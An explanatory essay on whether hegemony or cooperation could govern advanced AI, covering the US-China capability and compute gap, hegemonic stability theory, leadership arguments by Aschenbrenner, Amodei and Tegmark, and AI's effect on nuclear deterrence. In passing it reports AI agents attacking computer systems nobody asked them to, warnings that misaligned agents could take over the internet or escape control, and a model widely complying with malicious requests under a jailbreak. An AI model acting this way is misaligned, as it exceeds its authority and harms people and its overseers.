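# Hegemony or Cooperation: International Orders for Governing Advanced AI

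## What an international order is, and who leads in AI now

An international order is the settled rules, institutions and distribution of power that shape how states deal with one another. The order that followed the Second World War included a body of trade rules, a network of American alliances and a United Nations Security Council in which five states hold vetoes. Companies in two countries dominate advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which may change the economic and military standing of every state. This raises the question of what order could govern it. One answer is hegemony, in which one state, or a coalition acting as one, has enough power to set and enforce the main rules. Another is a cooperative order, in which the main rules rest on agreement among powers, none of which can impose them alone. An intermediate option is a coalition that leads the rest of the world but whose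 members can restrain the strongest among them.

### Anarchy, relative gains and the security dilemma

All these answers start from a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can enforce the promises states make. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. When Russia seized Crimea twenty years later, no court or police force could make it leave. States still keep most of their promises because they want to go on trading, care about their reputation, or fear retaliation, but each has to plan for the possibility that others will break theirs.

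Anarchy also makes states compare their gains with their rivals'. A state's absolute gain from a deal is what it gets, and its relative gain is how much more or less it gets than its rival. The American decision to let the chip designer Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, under certain conditions, involves both. Nvidia earns money and Chinese laboratories get computing power, so both countries gain in absolute terms. But if the chips add more to Chinese power than the revenue adds to American power, the United States loses in relative terms. How much this should worry a government depends on what the rival could do with its larger gain. Few governments worry about a neighbour's new wealth unless the neighbour is hostile and can turn that wealth into weapons.

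A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another state less safe, and the second state's reaction leaves both worse off. In the 1960s the Soviet Union built a missile defence around Moscow. American planners feared it would weaken their ability to retaliate, and they responded in part by putting several warheads on each missile, which left Moscow facing more warheads than before. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that competition over advanced AI could produce a similarly intense dilemma. They point out that nobody can count AI capability as analysts count planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe stress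 that civilian and military AI are often the same thing, and that an inspector trying to tell them apart would need to look deep into a state's military and commercial secrets.

### What the AI terms mean, and why states might see power in them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. There is no agreed test for it. Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues could each choose a definition, and the editors found that most had in mind a system that performs valuable tasks at or above human level, over a wide range, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. The Trump administration also uses the word, shortened to SI, for AI in general, so in an American statement it may not mean AI this capable. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and military power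 at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. These terms don't always apply to the same system. A system that excelled only at engineering might transform armies without being general, while an AGI that firms and ministries were slow to adopt might transform little for years.

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that results when AI does the research that improves AI. AI systems write code and run experiments that produce better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Rendall and colleagues add that this loop could extend to chip design and chip manufacturing capacity, and they think its early stages are arguably visible in the work coding agents already do at AI companies. They cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade. The main reason for doubt is that a new design must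 still go through procurement, production and training before it changes an economy or an army, and those steps may not speed up much. Forecasts have moved towards faster progress. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the aggregate estimate was an even chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but many experts now expect this within a decade.

Several arguments suggest that governments will treat AI as a source of power as well as wealth. If it only made countries richer, they could treat it like electricity and bargain over shares. But economic growth also pays for armies, and AI might find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence good enough to cancel a nuclear deterrent. An intelligence explosion might also turn a modest lead into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let its holder dominate the world if it chose.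 That would end anarchy among states, because one state would stand above the others.

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, rejects the nuclear part of this. A disarming first strike has to work the first time, nobody can rehearse it, and the defender can use decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from any network. So even a state with enormous AI-driven advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The argument looks strong for the nine states that have nuclear weapons but is less reassuring for the more than 180 others. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe, so a government might attack because it fears a capability its rival could never have built.

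Policy already reflects such beliefs. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains American limits on chip exports to China as an attempt to win in advanced AI, with semiconductors only as the means. Chatham House, the British institute of international affairs, likewise says the main goal of the US-China competition is an advantage that rivals could not match. Governments that think this way care most about relative gains, so a deal that would enrich both sides can look like a defeat to one of them.

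### Who leads in December 2026

The United States has the best models. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index, and every model that has led it since 2023 came from an American company. Through the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Measures from 2026 differ on how the gap has changed since. In April the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. By July the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for the leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. That summer Chinese companies released five strong models in eight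 weeks. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, appeared to match Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Business Standard's *China's AI advance creates 'death zone' for rival US model makers*. In October Bloomberg Intelligence put the difference at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

The autumn seems to have reversed some of this. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public model, scored 65 on another composite index, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. The US government had tightened its rules on renting foreign data centres to Chinese firms, and American companies had made it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs. The article projects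 that the Chinese lag will reach nine months.

The 3% and 18-point figures are less contradictory than they look. Bloomberg's 3% compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a single benchmark, LiveBench, and two models that both do well on one set of questions can differ a good deal on harder work, including cyber operations, which bear directly on power. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which had just topped a coding leaderboard, performed significantly below the most recent American systems. A fair estimate of the lag in general capability is six to nine months, with wide variation by task.

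The American lead in compute (the computing power used to train and run AI, mostly from specialised chips in data centres) is far larger. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's big new sites, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The national shares are based on customs records, which can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's total compute through 2025.

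A few companies hold much of what is attributed to "the United States." Epoch AI calculated that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of Chinese ones that take turns near the top. A government therefore could not halt Chinese progress by crippling one firm.

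The compute gap persists because a few firms control the steps of making an AI chip. Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). To make its most advanced chips, TSMC needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Export controls keep those machines out of China. Epoch AI expects this to limit Chinese factories to roughly the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade, while TSMC moves on to 1.4 nanometres.

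For now, the tighter constraint is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A shortage of this memory is the main reason Huawei will make only 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power will be less than 4% of Nvidia's. If Huawei has to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, that share could stay near 1% through 2028.

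China also has a control point, because it refines the great majority of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, weapons and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 Beijing announced sweeping export controls on them, then suspended the broadest ones for a year after the American and Chinese presidents met. The threat showed that each country depends on the other, though not equally. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The American lead in compute also depends on governments that Washington does not control, since TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and South Korean firms make much of the memory.

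These figures go out of date quickly. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared; models without that technique improved by 6 points a year. For comparison, about 8 points separate OpenAI's GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In 2026, Nvidia is expected to produce chips with the computing power of 23 million of its older H100s, more than the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted as the world's total capacity. If AI progresses steadily, a lag of six to nine months means that China gets each capability a little later, but the same lag could be decisive in an intelligence explosion. Much of the disagreement about hegemony comes from different expectations about which will happen.

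### Six possible orders, and what "durable" means

Two scales help to sort international orders: how concentrated power is, and how far rules bind the powerful as well as everyone else. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) uses related scales for AI regulation, from centralised to decentralised institutions and from binding "hard" law to voluntary "soft" law. Those scales describe the rules but not the power behind them, so they don't show whether a single central institution serves one powerful actor or restrains many.

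| Order | Who holds power | What binds the powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Single hegemon | One state | Its own laws and self-restraint |
| Leading coalition | One state and the allies that follow it | Little; the coalition's rules fall mainly on outsiders |
| Coalition that binds its leader | The same group | Votes, vetoes or shared control of key technology, which let members stop the leader |
| Pact between rivals | Two or a few powers | Terms each side accepts and can answer if the other breaks them |
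| Universal body | Many states, or the body itself | Common rules that cover the strong as well as the weak |
| No order | Whoever is ahead at the moment | Nothing settled |

The first two are forms of hegemony. The pact and the universal body are cooperative, but a universal body could still concentrate power more than any hegemon has if it ran all advanced AI research itself, as American planners proposed for atomic energy in 1946. One that only inspected laboratories would leave the distribution of power unchanged. A coalition that binds its leader concentrates power as much as the leading coalition does, but adds enforceable rules.

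In late 2026, power is concentrated and rules are weak. Tallberg and colleagues found no core institution for AI in 2023, and Chatham House judges that no international body has made substantial progress since. Fragments of several orders exist: Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on supply chains; WAICO, a Chinese-backed organisation for AI cooperation; and talks between Washington and Beijing.

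An international order is durable if it can survive changes of government, shifts of power and cheating. The United States has joined the Paris climate agreement twice and left it twice as presidents changed. Shifts of power are harder to withstand. Japan agreed by treaty in 1922 to keep a smaller battleship fleet than Britain's or America's, then gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, once it was strong enough to want more. The Soviet Union cheated on the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which it had signed, by secretly running a huge programme to make them. With AI, a shift of power may be the first of these strains to arise, because the balance of compute written into a treaty could be out of date before parliaments ratified it. A durable order is also not necessarily a good one. A dictatorship that used AI to watch and control its subjects might survive all three strains,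 which would be an example of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes nearly impossible to reverse.

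## Hegemony and the argument that one power should lead

A state can be well ahead in AI without being a hegemon. Scholars of international relations use "primacy" to mean being the strongest state, and the United States has primacy in AI compute. It does not have hegemony, since it cannot make Chinese laboratories follow its rules. An empire has more control than a hegemon. In *Empires* (1986), Michael Doyle wrote that an imperial power governs another society's domestic affairs, while a hegemon mostly shapes its conduct abroad. Britain ruled India as an empire. The United States led NATO without ruling France, and it withdrew its troops after France told them to leave in 1966.

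In a 2006 essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more extreme case, which he called a singleton. This is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can block any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or an AI system. Unlike a hegemon, which can decline and lose to a challenger, a singleton has no challengers. Advocates of American leadership in AI don't always distinguish these ideas. A one-year lead is primacy. Getting every other country to accept American safety rules would be hegemony, and a decisive strategic advantage could produce a singleton if its holder used it.

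### Why an order might need a leader

The economist Charles Kindleberger gave the classic argument for a leader in *The World in Depression* (1973). He thought the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. In his view, a leader was needed to keep a market open for goods that other countries couldn't sell, go on lending when private lenders stopped, and rescue banks in a panic. This kind of stability is close to a public good, because countries enjoy it whether or not they pay for it, so each would rather let others pay. A big enough country will pay anyway, because its own share of the benefit is greater than the whole cost. Suppose a public good costs 10 and is worth 30 to the world. A country that receives 40% of the benefit gets 12, so it gains even if it pays the whole cost. If ten countries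 each receive 10%, each gets 3, and none will provide the good alone.

Stopping a dangerous AI project would pose the same problem. Every country would be safer, but whoever stopped the project would bear the burden and the risk of retaliation.

Robert Gilpin took a less generous view of leaders in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), arguing that a dominant state writes rules that serve it and enforces them because it profits. Over time, enforcement gets more expensive, the leader's technology spreads and other economies grow faster, until the rules no longer match the distribution of power. Gilpin thought great wars had usually resolved this mismatch. *Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) also expects American power to decline relative to others, but notes that the most recent such shift, the end of the Cold War, was fairly peaceful. If Gilpin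 is right, American rules for AI would last about as long as the American lead.

Duncan Snidal showed in a 1985 article that the public-goods argument doesn't require a single leader. In the example above, three countries each get 20% of the benefit, which is worth 6. None would pay 10 alone, but if they split the cost, each pays about 3.3 and comes out ahead. Because there are only three, each knows that the deal will probably collapse if it drops out. So when a hegemon declines, a small group may be able to take over its role. Snidal also pointed out that a state strong enough to supply order can force others to pay for it, which might leave them worse off than without a hegemon. Advanced AI fits the small-group argument well in one respect, since companies in two countries build nearly all the leading models. But each member also has to see whether the others are doing their part, and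 secret training runs are harder to observe than bank rescues.

Robert Keohane, who had named this body of ideas "the theory of hegemonic stability", argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can outlive the state that founded them. They show members who is keeping the rules, and they spare governments from bargaining over every issue from scratch. Because such institutions are harder to build than to keep, states may keep them after the founder has declined. The International Monetary Fund, for example, outlived the system of fixed exchange rates that its founders designed it to run. Keohane and colleagues credit John Ikenberry with a similar conclusion about the liberal order as a whole. Keohane's cases came from trade, money and oil, where states can usually respond to a violation before it ruins them, but a violation in AI might be too large to respond to. There is also no AI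 institution yet that is worth inheriting. A defender of hegemony can therefore accept Keohane's argument and still say that a leader should use its strength to found one.

### Whether a unipolar world is stable

After the Soviet Union collapsed, only one great power remained, an arrangement that scholars call unipolarity. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that it would be lasting and peaceful. He reasoned that no rival could match the United States because it led in economic, military and technological power, and that any state that grew strong enough to try would alarm its own neighbours first. Kenneth Waltz argued in 2000 that unipolarity was the least durable international arrangement. He thought that dominant powers take on too many tasks, and that even a restrained one frightens other states because they can't be sure it will stay restrained.

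Nuno Monteiro argued that unipolarity could last without being peaceful. He thought it could last because nuclear weapons let other major states feel secure without matching American power. But he calculated in 2011 that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Weak states at odds with Washington had no other great power to protect them, so some sought nuclear weapons, and Washington sometimes threatened or used force in response.

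The record since 1991 supports parts of all three views. For two decades no alliance formed to match American power. Then China grew into a rival, and several of its neighbours moved closer to the United States. Wohlforth's argument currently transfers poorly to AI because it depends on a lead in every kind of power. China is strong in manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics, and Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why these should be treated as secondary while model capabilities count as decisive.

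### How the case for AI leadership has changed since 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out an early and influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. He expected superintelligence to bring a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes this phrase as the central assumption of the case for racing. Aschenbrenner wanted a government-controlled project and a lead of a year or two, so that the United States could use some of that time for safety work. Under his plan, once American victory looked certain, the United States would offer China and others a share of the benefits if they accepted limits on what they built.

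In October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed an "entente" of democracies in *Machines of Loving Grace*. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the plan at length in his reply, *The Hopium Wars* (2024). The democracies would secure their supply chains, scale up AI quickly and deny chips to adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and offer the technology's benefits to any country that supported them, until even their worst adversaries were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. The democracies would act both as Kindleberger's leader, which supplies benefits that others want, and as Gilpin's, which enforces rules that suit itself.

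In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in early 2025, Amodei described two possible worlds. If China obtained millions of advanced chips, the world would be bipolar, and China might pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies would be the only leading power for a while, and AI that helped build better AI might make their advantage last. He added in a footnote that the aim was to prevent military dominance by authoritarian states, and that everyone should share in the medical and scientific benefits.

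In 2026 Amodei put conditions on this position. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his January essay held that democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months and describes the competition as having no finish line. Amodei changed his position more in September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democracies, then attempting to coordinate with authoritarian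 governments. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wanted legal speed limits, but still rejected a pause and insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Amodei therefore no longer supports "scaling quickly", but he still wants democracies to lead.

Amodei has a financial stake in this argument. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and talks of a $30 trillion market. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, and if every company slowed down together, the leader would stay ahead. Other companies have also found the story of a race useful. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate in 2018 that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition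 would mean falling behind Chinese firms. The argument for a lead may still be right, but these interests are a reason to check its premises against evidence that the companies did not supply.

The American government wants dominance for simpler reasons. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead partly so that the leader can be cautious, whereas President Trump treats the lead as a goal in itself. An executive order of January 2025 made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the AI Action Plan that July called for dominance that nobody could question or challenge. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump opposed slowing down for fear of losing the lead. Two weeks later, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, he predicted a winner, a loser and probably no second place. On the same day, he and the heads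 of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safeguards and outside audits.

### Five premises for AI hegemony, and the objections to them

The arguments of Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Anthropic differ in detail, but together they amount to this:

1. Some state will lead in advanced AI, whatever anyone prefers.
2. A wide lead gives the leader time to make its systems safe.
3. A leader can stop dangerous projects elsewhere.
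4. A democratic leader is better than the likely alternative, the Chinese Communist Party.
5. Nobody can rely on rivals to keep an agreement.

If all five hold, the democracies, which in practice means the United States, should build a wide lead and keep it.

Some state will almost certainly be ahead in AI, but the argument for hegemony requires a lead large enough to set the rules. American and Chinese models have usually been months apart, and He and colleagues think it unlikely that one power will monopolise a radical breakthrough in the near term, because advanced technology spreads so fast. Anthropic, however, argues that a lead in compute compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and AI systems that do research will speed up this process. This is plausible, but the gap in models has stayed far narrower than the gap in chips, so the compounding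 is still mostly a forecast. Even a wide lead might not give a state control over others.

The claim that a lead gives more time for safety rests on what happens in a close race, where companies under pressure release models with less testing and governments hesitate to regulate. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) could greatly reduce the danger. Gaining that time requires a lead of a year or two, unless the rival also slows down, which is why Anthropic wants such a wide lead. If a country is eight months ahead and stops, its rival catches up in eight months. If it slows to half speed instead, the lead lasts sixteen months, but the country makes eight months of progress in that time, so it still gains only eight extra months. The rival might slow down to some extent, since Chinese laboratories learn partly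 by copying American models.

No single American company owns the national lead. If Anthropic spent eight months on safety, OpenAI would pass it long before any Chinese firm did. A lead over China therefore improves safety only if somebody makes all the American companies slow down together, which the president has opposed. Amodei proposes that companies in democracies coordinate, with government help where the law is an obstacle. That should be easier to arrange than a deal with Beijing, and the September accord is a start, but it sets no limit on speed. For now, the United States has some of the lead that the argument requires, but no mechanism for using it to improve safety.

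Aschenbrenner's model for stopping dangerous projects abroad was nuclear non-proliferation, which relied on American power. It kept the number of nuclear states low, but India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, when American power was near its peak, and North Korea followed in 2006. AI might be easier to police because chips are so hard to make, but the number needed for any given capability keeps falling. Amodei guessed in early 2025 that better methods were cutting the computing needed for a given result about fourfold a year. At that rate, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 6,000 of the same chips two years later. Export controls can therefore delay a dangerous project, perhaps long enough to prepare defences, but they can't block it permanently. To do that, the leading power would have to control ever smaller data centres or use force, which is very dangerous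 against a nuclear power such as China.

Anthropic gives good reasons to fear Chinese hegemony. It argues that dictators have always depended on people to watch and punish other people, and that AI could remove this limit on repression. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security services already use facial recognition and biometric data on a huge scale. It also cites weaker safety practices in China: only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

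Advocates of American hegemony say less about whether it would be good for people outside the United States, who can't vote there. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for a tiny minority and especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. Katzke and Futerman add that a system able to dominate other countries would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, which might destroy the democracy that was the reason for preferring American leadership. Defenders can reply that courts, elections and a free press give even foreigners some protection, and that American hegemony should be compared with Chinese hegemony, not with an ideal. This reply works if one of the two countries must dominate, but it doesn't show that a democratic hegemon would be better than a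 balance in which neither could.

There are historical reasons to distrust agreements, such as the Soviet biological weapons programme. But distrust also undermines the entente, Amodei's 2024 plan, which asked China to give up competing and accept a share of the benefits from a coalition with superior arms. If rivals' promises are unreliable, Beijing has no reason to believe that the coalition would keep sharing once China could no longer resist. Pursuing a lead can also make agreement harder to reach. After Amodei's September essay, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global governance of AI, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi*. The *Global Times*, a state newspaper, saw a bid to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

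Anthropic holds that talks with China go best when the United States has a large lead. The history of arms control gives this view some support. In 1983 the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe and the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks, but four years later the two signed a treaty that required both to give up that whole class of weapon. The precedent supports using a lead as a bargaining chip, which means being willing to trade it away. But Amodei's latest proposal is to seek coordination with China while keeping the export controls.

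### Tegmark's reply: a race nobody can win

All five premises assume that the leader will control the AI it builds. Tegmark thinks it probably won't. In *The Hopium Wars* he distinguishes an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. If a system then escaped control, it would matter little whether it was American or Chinese.

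Tegmark would instead push ahead with "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps with specific goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it does for aircraft and medicines. Companies could not build potentially uncontrollable AGI until they could show quantitatively that it was safe. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, because neither government wants to lose power to a machine, and then to press the rest of the world to follow.

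Amodei agrees with Tegmark that loss of control is possible but disagrees about how likely it is. In his November essay he writes that careful choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But events have moved him somewhat closer to Tegmark's view. In his September essay he warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and he now wants laws to prevent AI from improving itself without human restraint. Tegmark's plan has a weakness too, because a government that thought the control problem was nearly solved would have a strong reason to build AGI first, and standards adopted out of self-interest would not stop it.

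Much therefore depends on how hard AI is to control. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give its first owner military dominance only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since slower growth would let other states keep up. The difficulty for anyone who wants a decisive lead is that, in theory, the owner is also most likely to lose control when growth is that fast.

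## When a lead in AI becomes control over other states

A state could build superintelligence first, keep control of it, and still be unable to make other states obey. Making them obey would require a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead, in technology and other areas, great enough to allow "complete world domination".

This standard is hard to meet. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but even this monopoly did not let it give the Soviet Union orders. In 1948 it had only about 50 bombs, and its planners doubted that these could stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe.

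A lead in AI might meet the standard militarily, economically or politically. The leader might disarm its rivals or make itself safe from their weapons. Its economy might grow until everyone else's output was trivial by comparison. Or the people running the first AGI project might end up making the decisions that matter for everyone, without conquering anybody. These routes can reinforce each other, since a much richer state can buy better weapons, but they face different obstacles.

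### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that this ability broke the old link between wealth and safety. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of the population of the United States, yet Washington can't safely depose its government and hasn't been able to make it give up its weapons. Fearon compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the prize. A state that led in AI would still face this kind of contest in a nuclear crisis, even if it had a huge economy and excellent drones.

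To escape nuclear deterrence, the leader would have to prevent retaliation. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to do this. A state could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

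Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, including sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes, and by steering fleets of underwater drones. But the other side can jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. The attacker also has to find every submarine at the same moment, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The US Navy could not have found every Soviet submarine even between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was good at tracking them because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic.

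*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined the technologies that might expose submarines and found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out a pulse, improves detection. That improvement is gradual, and Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Mobile launchers are more exposed. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on trucks, and AI can search satellite images for them much faster than human analysts can. That shrinks the area an attacker would have to bombard. The defender can hang nets over roads, build dummy trucks, move under cloud or drive faster. These measures are cheap and need no advanced AI, so even a state that is far behind can use them.

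AI's effect on command systems is the most uncertain, because AI is already good at finding software flaws and nobody outside these secret networks knows how many they have. A cyberattack might delay an order to retaliate, but probably not for long. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the captain to fire if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. The attacker also couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery.

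Missile defence is the approach the United States is openly pursuing, through President Trump's planned Golden Dome. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that such a shield would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, mostly for interceptors in orbit. All 7,800 of these interceptors together could engage only 10 targets at once, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. A single Russian Borei-class submarine carries 16 missiles. With its other layers included, the system could deal with a North Korean attack, but a full-scale attack by a power such as Russia would overwhelm it, according to Federal News Network's *CBO estimates Golden Dome could cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026).

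Fearon adds that a perfect shield against missiles would push rivals towards other ways of delivering a bomb. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances by itself. States could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs, and leave them there. If the oceans became transparent, Russia could move submarines to Lake Baikal and China to Lake Qinghai, out of reach of hostile navies.

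In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues, by contrast, that a lead in AI could undermine deterrence by making defense cheaper. Deterrence has held because hiding or adding a weapon costs less than finding or stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. But much of the cost of aerospace hardware comes from intellectual work. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build. If the leader's interceptors cost $100,000 while its rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would be reversed. The leader could also afford radar satellites to look for submarines and missile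 trucks, drones to follow the submarines, and enough interceptors to stop whatever survived a first strike.

This is a serious challenge to Fearon because it requires only that the leading state can afford far more of everything than its rival, not that it has a miraculous weapon. But a tenfold saving may not be enough. If interceptors became ten times cheaper, the same budget would buy 78,000 of them, and if their performance grew in proportion, they could engage about 100 targets at once. Russia has more than 300 land-based missiles, and decoys cost much less than missiles. Pimpale's plan for finding submarines also relies partly on detecting their wakes from space, and Sanchez's findings cast doubt on that method. Even with cheaper hardware, a president would not know whether the plan would work. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that was 100% certain where all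 of China's nuclear weapons were.

These replies to Pimpale assume that defenders have time to react. Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff could change the conclusion, and Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds. If military procurement continues at roughly its present speed, though, a lead in AI does not seem enough to gain military control over a nuclear power that maintains its forces. It is more likely to be enough against states without nuclear weapons.

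Trying to turn a lead in AI into control over other states could be dangerous even if it failed. Horowitz (2026) argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation when they are confident they could retaliate. A leading state that seemed to be escaping deterrence would weaken its rivals' confidence, and might tempt one of them to attack while it still could.

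### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In 2025 Tom Davidson of Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, asked whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. In recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and when everyone grows at the same steady rate, shares of world output don't change. Davidson thinks AGI and capable robots could end this pattern. A country could spend its output on more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger, so the largest economy would pull away. Most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth this much.

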